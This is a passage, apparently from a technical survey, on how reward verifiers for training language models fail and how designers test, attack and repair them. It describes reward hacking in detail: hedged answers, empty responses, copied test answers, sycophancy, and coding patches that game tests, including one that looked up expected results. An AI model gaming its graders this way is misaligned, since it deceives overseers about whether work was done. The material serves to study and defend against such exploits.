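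Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain configuration's. For instance, both accept ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but reject it when a line break follows. Xin concludes that simple clean-up would help more than better parsing of mathematics. However, these percentages partly reflect the test set, because about half of the LaTeX configuration's cases and two thirds of the plain configuration's changed only whitespace or punctuation.

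Failure rates avoid this problem, and they support the conclusion better for the LaTeX configuration than for the plain one. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites but only 2.8% of all others, so fixing this weakness would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to 98.6%. The plain configuration rejected 50% of these rewrites and 38% of the others, so the same fix would raise its acceptance rate only to 88%. A total can also obscure failures on rare forms. For example, the LaTeX configuration rejected 37.5% of sets, but the test contained only 634 of them.

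The two configurations of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of the correct rewrites. On answers in scientific notation, which the audit treats as a matter of contract, one configuration accepted every answer and the other rejected them all. A designer therefore has to test the exact configuration that will run in training. The audit didn't involve any training, and real policies don't produce the 43 variations equally often, so its percentages don't predict how many correct rollouts the grader would reject in a given run.

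### A tolerance that fails at 10,000

The cascade accepts a number a in place of the reference b if

|a − b| / |b| ≤ 0.0001

If the reference is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 passes because its relative error is 1/10,000, or 0.0001, but if the reference is 9,999, an answer of 10,000 fails because 1/9,999 is slightly over the limit. The permitted error grows with the reference, so if the correct answer is a city's population of one million, an answer can be off by 100 people and still pass.

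Xin tested this with answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 of them where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate was 16.0%, but that rate depends only on the share of references that were large. A set of problems about school classes might have a rate near zero, and a set about national budgets a rate near 100%. Breaking the results down by reference size makes the fault easy to see. The simplest fix is to require an exact match whenever the problem expects an exact whole number, and to keep the tolerance for measured or rounded quantities.

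### Responses that do no work

An empty response is the easiest test case to write, and it sometimes passes. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles requests from airline and retail customers, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks without knowing the ticket rules.

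The retail tasks have a smaller version of the same fault. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 tasks. Its test of the grader replayed three fixed runs without calling a model: a stored run that had passed, the same run with one database entry corrupted, and the same run with a wrong answer. The grader correctly scored them 1, 0 and 0. A grader can therefore pass sensible near-miss tests and still reward an agent that does nothing.

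Sometimes the error is in the code that adds up the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent read a chapter and stopped without writing the summary. The grader's validity check marked the empty submission invalid, but the scoring code gave it a perfect score. A designer should therefore test the whole path from response to reward, not just the comparison step.

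Empty responses matter even more in training than in a benchmark, because every policy can learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs with a yes-or-no judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly because the policy converged to empty outputs. Empty outputs made up 88% of the judge's false positives.

Some benchmarks now routinely include such tests. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks across several services, reports that an agent which gives one fixed reply and uses no tools passes none of its 397 validation tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) analyses Terminal-Bench's review records, which include runs of both the reference solution and an empty one. Running the reference solution catches tasks that nobody can pass.

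### Error rates from a labelled sample

Made-up cases show which errors are possible but not how often they occur. Estimating that requires labeling a sample of real outputs and comparing the labels with the verifier's results. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a task in which the policy receives a false mathematical claim and has to give a counterexample. Each claim has its own Python verifier, written by a language model, which checks that the example meets the claim's conditions and contradicts its conclusion.

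They audited the verdicts because judging the source code of the verifiers had proved slow and subjective. One of the team, who had graduate-level training in the subject, judged 177 outputs independently of the verifiers. The results fill in a *confusion matrix*, a table that sets verdicts against the truth:

| | Valid counterexample | Invalid counterexample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 99 | 2 | 101 |
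| Verifier rejected | 2 | 74 | 76 |

The verifiers were right in 173 of 177 cases, or 97.7%. Zouak and colleagues call 2/101, or 2.0%, the false-accept rate, but it is the share of acceptances that were wrong. The false positive rate has a different denominator, all invalid outputs. It can't come straight from the table either, because the team chose how many accepted and rejected outputs to label. If the verifier accepts a share q of everything the policy writes, the false positive rate is

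(q × 2/101) / (q × 2/101 + (1 − q) × 74/76)

This gives 2.0% for q = 0.5, 0.2% for a weak policy with q = 0.1, and 15% for a strong one with q = 0.9. The audited models passed roughly a third to a half of the test problems, so their rate was probably between 1% and 2%. Sampling by verdict is still sensible when one kind of verdict is rare, as long as the designer also records q. With a plain random sample, as in the earlier audit of three answer extractors, the designer can calculate both error rates directly from the counts.

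The four disagreements were more informative than the percentage. One rejected output was valid, but the prompt had described the required notation wrongly. In another case, the supposedly false claim was true, and the model had correctly declined to give a counterexample. Better verifier code would not have fixed either problem. However, one verifier wrongly accepted an example that did not contradict the conclusion, which seems to conflict with the paper's statement that no error traced back to an incorrect verifier.

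Of the 177 outputs, 146 came from policies trained against these verifiers, so the sample could have revealed a learned exploit, but the team found none. However, only one person labelled the outputs, and with two errors in 101, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 7%.

Finding no errors at all also leaves room for some. Suppose a designer runs 300 wrong answers and the verifier rejects every one. If its false positive rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

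0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The test therefore makes a rate above 1% unlikely, at 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.5% would often produce the same result. In general, zero errors in n independent cases puts the upper limit at about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers. A 1% limit is still high for a run as long as that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained with rule-based rewards alone. If half of the run's 5.3 million graded responses were wrong, a 1% rate would give about 27,000 undeserved rewards.

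The cases also have to be independent, and several responses to the same prompt are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt, although prompt difficulty may explain part of it. That correlation reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7. About 300 responses, eight per prompt, then carry as much information as 64 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Labelling one response to each of 300 prompts is a much better use of the effort.

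### Why a low rate does not make training safe

A verifier's error rate on a fixed set of responses may not hold during training, because training changes the responses. Suppose that one wrong response in 1,000 contains a phrase that always earns a reward. A test with 300 wrong responses would have a 74% chance of not including the phrase. But if each training step uses 512 responses and half of them are wrong, the phrase would appear about once every four steps. If the policy learns to use it every time, the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

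Error rates can also shift without an exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without reference solutions correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. They conclude that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

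A designer can look for likely exploits by searching the untrained model's outputs for patterns that earn more than they should. The steps are to sample several thousand responses, grade them with the verifier, and have a trusted check regrade the ones that earned a reward. The designer then groups the responses by features such as their first words, their length, or the form of the final answer. Suppose 8,000 responses give these counts, and the verifier accepts every correct response:

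| Pattern | Responses | Correct | Wrong but rewarded | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 8,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 0.27 |
| Opens with "Let's" | 3,000 | 780 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Two answers joined by "or" | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0.90 |

The overall false positive rate is low, at 2% (120 of 6,000), but three quarters of the false positives come from hedged answers. A policy that always hedged would more than triple its reward while getting nothing right. Responses that open with "Let's" are thirty times as common as hedged answers, but the opening is harmless because these responses earn no more reward than average.

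Whether a policy would learn to hedge depends on how common hedging is and on its conditional advantage, which uses the advantages an accurate verifier would give. The conditional advantage is negative here because hedged answers are always wrong, even though the faulty verifier rewards most of them. Policies sometimes don't learn rare patterns of this kind, but fixing the verifier takes less work than finding out whether a policy would. Zhang screened test suites in much the same way, but this kind of screening can't find patterns that the model starts to produce only later in training.

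### Distances between reward functions

A more ambitious idea is to compute how far a reward function is from the true one and derive a limit on the damage training with it could do. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a distance, called EPIC. Until then, researchers had usually judged a reward by training a policy with it, which takes a lot of computation and can mislead. For example, if a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first and C second, the trained policy still goes to A, and the mistake shows only when A becomes unavailable.

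EPIC first removes differences between rewards that can't affect which policy is best. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Its standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where γ is the weight of future rewards and E averages over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. For a language model that gives a single response, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. Nothing follows it, so γ is 0 and only R(s, a, s′) − E[R(s, A, S′)] remains. This is the reward minus the average reward for the prompt, the same subtraction that GRPO makes.

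The distance then depends on ρ, the correlation between the two standardised rewards:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. For right-or-wrong rewards on one prompt, the correlation is ρ = J √(p(1 − p)) / σ, where p is the share of correct responses and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. When 20% of responses are correct, the two verifiers with J = 0.6 from the earlier section have distances of 0.36 (strict) and 0.51 (lenient). EPIC adds little to the confusion matrix here, since it combines the same error rates into one number.

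Its real attraction is a theorem. Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

of true reward, compared with the best policy. This loss is called *regret*. ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K expresses how well the test data cover what the optimal policies do. If such a policy produces some response 2,000 times as often as it appears in the test data, K is at least 2,000.

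If the phrase appears in one wrong response in 1,000 and half of all responses are wrong, the distance between the faulty and the true reward is only 0.022. But the phrase then appears in one response in 2,000, and a policy that always uses it earns full reward, so K is at least 2,000. The theorem's bound on the loss is therefore several hundred points, which is uninformative because the reward can't exceed 1.

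Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, showed that EPIC can't limit the loss as a share of the range of possible true rewards, and they developed a family of distances that can. A STARC distance standardises both rewards, divides each by its size and measures the difference. For any change of policy that the wrong reward favours or regards as neutral, the loss in true reward is at most

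U × (best possible true reward − worst possible true reward) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. They also proved a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some such change really would do harm. In 49,152 comparisons on small random environments with 32 situations and four actions, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and up to 0.87 for the STARC versions they tried.

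Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared two rewards whose true distance was 0 and got an estimate of about 0.9, although the estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order. The space of possible language-model responses is much larger than the space in that task. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, which a designer with a faulty verifier usually doesn't have.

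Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a learned reward can have low error on its data set and still lead to bad behaviour once a policy optimises it. Skalse and colleagues explain that this happens because a test set measures accuracy only on the responses it contains, and optimisation necessarily moves the policy towards other responses.

Nobody appears to have published a use of EPIC or STARC on the rewards that train language models. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists both as ways to evaluate rewards, but the applications are in robotics and simulated control. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a model that reads images and text supplied the reward, and the EPIC distance between that reward and human success labels helped predict how well the trained policy performed. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models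 Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used EPIC to confirm that further training had brought such a model's reward closer to the true reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is the closest in subject. It applies EPIC to reward programs that language models wrote, but those programs train simulated robots.

The closest evidence for language models concerns accuracy alone. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and measured how much of that reward a policy lost by optimising one of the others. When the reward model only picked the best of several finished responses, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policy's results. With reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.61, and reward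 models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

The choice of test responses affected how well accuracy predicted those results. Taking them from the model to be trained did not consistently help. For reinforcement learning, the best predictor was accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones, probably because training moves the policy towards responses that score highly. Collecting more responses per prompt also helped, even with the same total number of labels. The advice to spread labels over many prompts applies to measuring an error rate, where using one response per prompt gives a tighter limit. Collecting several responses per prompt shows whether the verifier ranks them correctly, and GRPO uses that ranking.

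## Attacking the grader before training

Fixed examples test a grader only on responses that someone thought of in advance. Training keeps producing new responses, and each undeserved reward makes similar ones more common. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, tests its verifier with altered versions of known correct actions, but a policy in training exposed a flaw in the verifier's first version by learning to confuse its model judge. Fixed tests of reward models have the same limitation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher benchmark score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy, and that resistance to exploitation mattered more. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy built on a different base model from their own.

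An active test searches for responses that score well, then checks whether they deserve the score. The kind that needs the least compute is *fuzzing*, in which a program generates many inputs and feeds them directly to the verifier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing before any training. Other active tests use a model. In order of increasing compute, a designer can sample many responses and keep the best-scoring one, tell a capable model to earn the reward without solving the task, or train a policy for a short pilot run.

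### The arithmetic of search

*Best-of-n* selection samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. A trusted check then grades that response. If a fraction f of the model's responses uses a shortcut, the chance that at least one of n responses does is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a shortcut in 0.5% of responses, this gives:

| Responses per prompt | Chance that at least one uses the shortcut |
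|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 256 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 99.4% |

Training finds such a shortcut even with small groups, since 92% of steps with 512 responses would contain it.

Whether best-of-n selects a shortcut depends on how the other responses score. Suppose the shortcut appears in 0.5% of responses, and the verifier gives only 1 or 0, always accepts the shortcut, and makes no other mistakes. On a problem the model never solves, best-of-n selects the shortcut whenever it appears, so a search with n = 256 finds it 72% of the time. On a problem the model solves half the time, only about 1% of the rewarded responses use the shortcut (0.005/0.505), so a random choice among them rarely picks it, however large n is. A designer with a right-or-wrong verifier should therefore search on hard problems, or regrade every rewarded response instead of one per prompt. With a finer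 score, such as a judge's rating, best-of-n also selects the shortcut on easy problems if it outscores honest work.

### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well best-of-n imitates reinforcement learning. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised responses against the smaller models. With both methods, the true score, as given by the large model, rose at first and then fell.

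To describe these curves, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised responses have moved from the original policy. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the true scores followed

R_best-of-n = d (α − β d) and R_RL = d (α − β ln d)

where α describes the early gain and β the damage from optimising too far, each fitted separately for the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. But those 60 times as many samples raised the KL divergence only from 5.9 to 10, so best-of-n is an expensive way to move far from the original policy.

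Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so KL divergence is a poor way to match the two methods. Matching them by the smaller reward model's score worked better. When those scores were equal, the true scores were similar, although reinforcement learning lagged at first and later reached a higher peak. A falling true score under best-of-n is therefore a warning about the grader, but designers can't use it to predict the training step at which the trouble will start.

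Later theory supports the comparison only within limits. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, but only in a limiting case and with access to the optimal reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can train a worse policy than a less accurate one. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than training results. Best-of-n also chooses only among responses the model gives before training, so it can't reveal a habit that develops during training.

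### Predicting which fault a policy finds first

A sample from the starting policy can also show which of several known faults training will exploit first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* calculates the *exposure* of each pattern of empty or manipulative answers:

exposure = N × p × a

A pattern earns about N × p × a undeserved rewards per training step, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses that contain the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about 3 undeserved rewards per step.

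In its main experiments, a policy exploited a judge in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. In four further runs, the judge accepted the winning pattern only 61% or 69% of the time, compared with 90% or 86% for its rival, but the policy produced the winning pattern 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. Estimating p took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the number of responses in one training run.

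Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Fewer responses in each group earned a reward on these problems, so an undeserved reward produced about 2.6 times the advantage it did on easy ones.

The evidence comes from one small policy, and the patterns were so rare in it that the experimenters had to add them through fine-tuning. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. A designer can calculate exposure only for patterns already on the list.

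### Rajan's audit of coding tasks

A model instructed to cheat can find faults in a grader that nobody listed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used this method on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The model received the problem report, the tests that a fix had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the solution it must not give. It could propose up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those for which its stated confidence was high enough.

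A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared every passing patch with the reference fix, first removing copies by comparing the text. For the rest, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the program twice with the reference fix, dropped any input whose result varied between the two runs, and then ran the program with the patch. A task counts as *hackable* if some passing patch gives a different result from the reference on at least one input.

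With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 tasks. On three of these tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix itself, so 11 tasks were hackable. Without the comparison, the rate would have been 28.6% instead of 22.4%. Rajan then ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with the same prompt, and three times without the excerpt from the reference fix:

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case stated in the report |
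|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (57.8%) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

Every row used the same tests, so a rate of hackable tasks means little unless the attacker is named. Without the excerpt, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches were copies of the reference fix, compared with 4% with it. The shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one, although the model may also have memorised fixes from this well-known benchmark.

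The 57.8% probably overstates the danger to a training run, because a policy doesn't get part of the reference fix and nobody tells it to cheat. A patch that differs from the reference can also be a valid alternative, so the last column is the more cautious measure. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. But 35 of the 49 tasks were hackable in at least one of Sonnet 5.5's three runs with the excerpt, so a single run misses some faults.

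Rajan also checked whether other models benefit from weak tests. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked some of the tasks in its first run. In 134 public submissions, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the hacked tasks were easier to pass, with or without hacking, so a correlation with public results can't replace checking each patch.

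Attacks on newer benchmarks had mixed results. Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though engineers had spent 404 hours repairing that benchmark. A longer attack on 61 scientific tasks found nothing. But when Rajan altered the reference outputs, for example by scaling them or adding noise, 5 of 40 scientific graders accepted clearly wrong results. The attacks had missed all of these faults, so fixed near-miss tests are still needed alongside an active search.

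### Wrong fixes in training data

The same comparison can show whether weak tests have already rewarded incorrect solutions. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from 5,016 recorded solutions that its developers kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these and compared their results with those of the reference fixes, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on a case the problem report described.

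Some differences were harmless, such as a different order of items. A model reviewed the 169 cases and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. Both models judged 56 cases wrong, and at least one judged 92 wrong, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. In two other public data sets, the rates were 5.4% and 2.3%. One wrong fix checked for the random numbers in the test and looked up the expected results in a table. A model that imitates such solutions may start reinforcement learning with habits that a weak verifier then reinforces, as happened in *Countdown-Code*.

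The audit's three main attack runs and its comparisons on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model calls and required a few hours of running tests. Writing the comparison programs for the 873 recorded solutions cost another $45.88.

### When a repair is a repair

A test added to reject a wrong patch that passes the existing tests may also reject a correct one. Rajan had a model write such tests and ran each one on the reference fix, which failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Some of these 65 tests called functions incorrectly, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

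A test that rejects the reference fix can do more damage than the fault it was meant to repair, because it may give every correct solution a reward of zero. If a designer added three unchecked tests to a task and each independently had this failure rate, at least one would reject the reference fix 94% of the time.

Running a new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch leaves four possibilities:

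| Reference fix | Wrong patch | Effect of adding the test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the wrong patch |
| Passes | Passes | Changes nothing |
| Fails | Fails | Rejects correct work too |
| Fails | Passes | Rejects correct work and keeps the fault |

Only the first result is a repair, and two test runs are enough to establish it. Many projects instead ask a model judge whether a test blocks the patch. In Rajan's experiments, the judge answered yes 92 times, and running the tests could check 61 of those answers. Thirty were wrong, because 14 tests failed on the reference fix and 16 passed on both patches. A *gate* that discarded tests failing on the reference fix eliminated errors of the first kind, but 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were still wrong. In the run without a gate, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

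Execution should therefore decide wherever it can, because a judge adds only uncertainty to a question that a program can answer. A judge is still needed to decide whether a difference from the reference is a mistake, because the reference may itself be wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases from the training data, the recorded solution followed the problem report more closely than the reference did. So Rajan let the reviewing model dismiss a difference that execution had found, but never add one.

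Execution can also fail without anyone noticing. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. In other runs, the test writer worked from the wrong patches because a later experiment had overwritten a file. A checking script should stop with an error when a patch doesn't apply completely, and a skipped test should count as a failure. With these corrections, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually found in the SWE-agent-LM data.

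### Loops of attack and repair

Repairing one fault often leaves others to exploit. When *Which Loopholes Get Found?* blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited first, another took its place with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. The choice of which faults to repair also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

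*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) alternates between attacking a task's verifier and repairing it. One model tries to pass the verifier without solving the task, and a second changes the verifier to reject what the first did. A third then tries to solve the task honestly, and the change stays only if that model succeeds. The next attack targets the changed verifier. The team had first attacked 1,968 computer tasks and found 323 of them hackable, many in several ways.

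Their experiment with KernelBench, where a model has to write fast programs for graphics processors, shows why the honest solver matters. To save computation, they used the reference solution instead. The loop cut the success rates of attacks by two stronger models from 76% and 61% to zero, but the final verifier also rejected every honest solution by those models. The repairs had blocked a standard function that honest solutions commonly use but the reference doesn't. After the team relaxed two of the defences, the verifier accepted 98% and 92% of honest attempts and still stopped the attacks. A repaired verifier must therefore accept the reference solution, but that doesn't show that it will accept other honest solutions.

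A model acted as the solver on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Successful attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but accepted honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. One honest solution per repair was evidently not enough to keep the verifier from becoming too strict.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, added stronger safeguards. They first moved grading to a separate environment that the attacker couldn't change. Every repair then had to pass a review, accept all earlier honest solutions, and let a model solve the task afresh. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 tested the result:

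| State of the verifiers | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair after many attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| The same, without checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

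Repeated repair worked better than collecting attacks and repairing once. The verifiers in the last row are the worst for training, but a designer who measured only attacks would choose them. They have the fewest successful attacks only because they also reject many honest solutions.

An attacker that could read the verifier's code still succeeded 63.1% of the time. A policy in training normally can't read the code, but it gets feedback from far more attempts than the attacker in this test, so a long training run might exceed the lower success rate of 12.1%. Neither team trained a policy on its repaired verifiers, so the benefit for training is plausible but unmeasured.

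### Training an attacker

When a model is instructed to attack a grader, the results depend on which attacks it comes up with. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train the attacker with reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train an *auditor*, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The attacker gets more reward when its response both scores highly and fools the auditor.

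For examples of good work, the auditor gets responses that people preferred. Its bad examples are attacker responses that score above the preferred one while their activations differ from the rejected response in another direction than the preferred response's do. Once the auditor is trained, an ordinary policy trains on the reward

R_gated = R × A^γ

where γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, a response that the auditor considers 89% likely to be genuine keeps 79% of its reward, and one at 21% keeps only 4%. The formula needs positive rewards, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

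The team tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B in three separate tasks. *Sycophancy* means giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer:

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Programs that game the tests | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacks | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
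| Reward adjusted by the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the attacker's responses produced much of the improvement, so the attacks were useful even without the auditor. Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's further advantage to its continuous checking during training. But the auditor does not change as training proceeds, and the policy might learn to evade it in a longer run.

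The results also suggest that testing for one exploit at a time is too narrow. Training an attacker only to game programming tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detection transferred less well. An auditor trained on sycophancy was good at recognising padded answers, and one trained on padded answers was good at recognising sycophancy, but neither was much better than chance at recognising programs that gamed the tests. The method requires access to a reward model's activations, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary test suite or a judge model available only through a commercial interface.

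### Pilot runs

A pilot run uses the real grader and update, so it can reveal habits that develop only through training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, found that designers can extrapolate the results of stable training methods from smaller runs. But *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tested whether language models can forecast training runs, found that reward curves were hard to predict and that the forecasts didn't reliably catch failing runs.

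In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when a known exploit becomes common during training. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, each with one of two deliberate flaws. In some runs the policy could supply its own tests, and in the others the prompt showed example tests whose answers the policy could copy into its program. They define *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the flaw.

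The exploit's initial frequency didn't determine when the onset came, and some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and chance all affected the timing. More responses per prompt could bring the onset forward, as expected, because each extra response is another chance to find the exploit.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks three probabilities for every problem: a correct response, an exploit, or anything else. It learns from real runs how rewarding a response to one problem changes the probabilities on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups:

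| Basis of the prediction | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to ten small runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the large model | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator did better than real runs of the same set-up, probably because the onset varies so much by chance that five runs give a poor estimate of its median. The team also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, which delayed the onset in real runs by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

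The experiments with visible example tests are also relevant to the leaky test suites discussed earlier. At first, most undeserved rewards went to ordinary incorrect programs that happened to pass the examples. Programs with copied answers were much rarer, but they eventually received most of these rewards. Zhang's policies had not learned to copy answers.

The simulator can't find an unknown fault, because its reference runs must already contain the exploit and a detector must recognise it. The new runs must also draw on the same pool of problems. An ordinary pilot run can reveal an unknown fault, but only if it lasts long enough. In the main experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a pattern earned between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards before it took hold, and no pattern that started with fewer than about two such rewards per step took hold within 300 steps. Most of the exploits in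 Wang and colleagues' experiments also began too late for a 100-step pilot to catch. Hard problems and many responses per prompt should make a short pilot more likely to reveal an exploit, since both favoured early exploitation in these studies.

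## Monitoring and correcting the grader during training

Tests and attacks before training can't settle how well a verifier will work later, because training changes the responses it has to grade.

### Why measured error rates go stale

As the policy's responses change, false negatives may become rarer or more common, and false positives increase once the policy finds an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which the policy's own majority answer was used as the reference answer. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising.

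Simple arithmetic shows when drift must have occurred. For a false positive rate α, a false negative rate β and J = 1 − α − β,

average reward = α + J × accuracy

If the grader's error rates α and β stay fixed and J is positive, reward and accuracy rise and fall together. When reward rises while accuracy falls, as in the collapse that Huang and colleagues observed with a fine-tuned fallback, the error rates must have changed.

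The reward alone can't reveal when a verifier accepts a wrong answer, because that answer gets the same score as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a trainer observes during RLVR is generally not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct responses. The missing information has to come from *audits*, in which a trusted check regrades some of the responses.

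### What to log

The most informative record is therefore the oracle reward on a random sample, next to the training reward. The other records help to explain a gap between the two:

| Pattern in the log | Likely meaning | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises, oracle reward doesn't | The policy exploits false positives | Accepted responses that are wrong |
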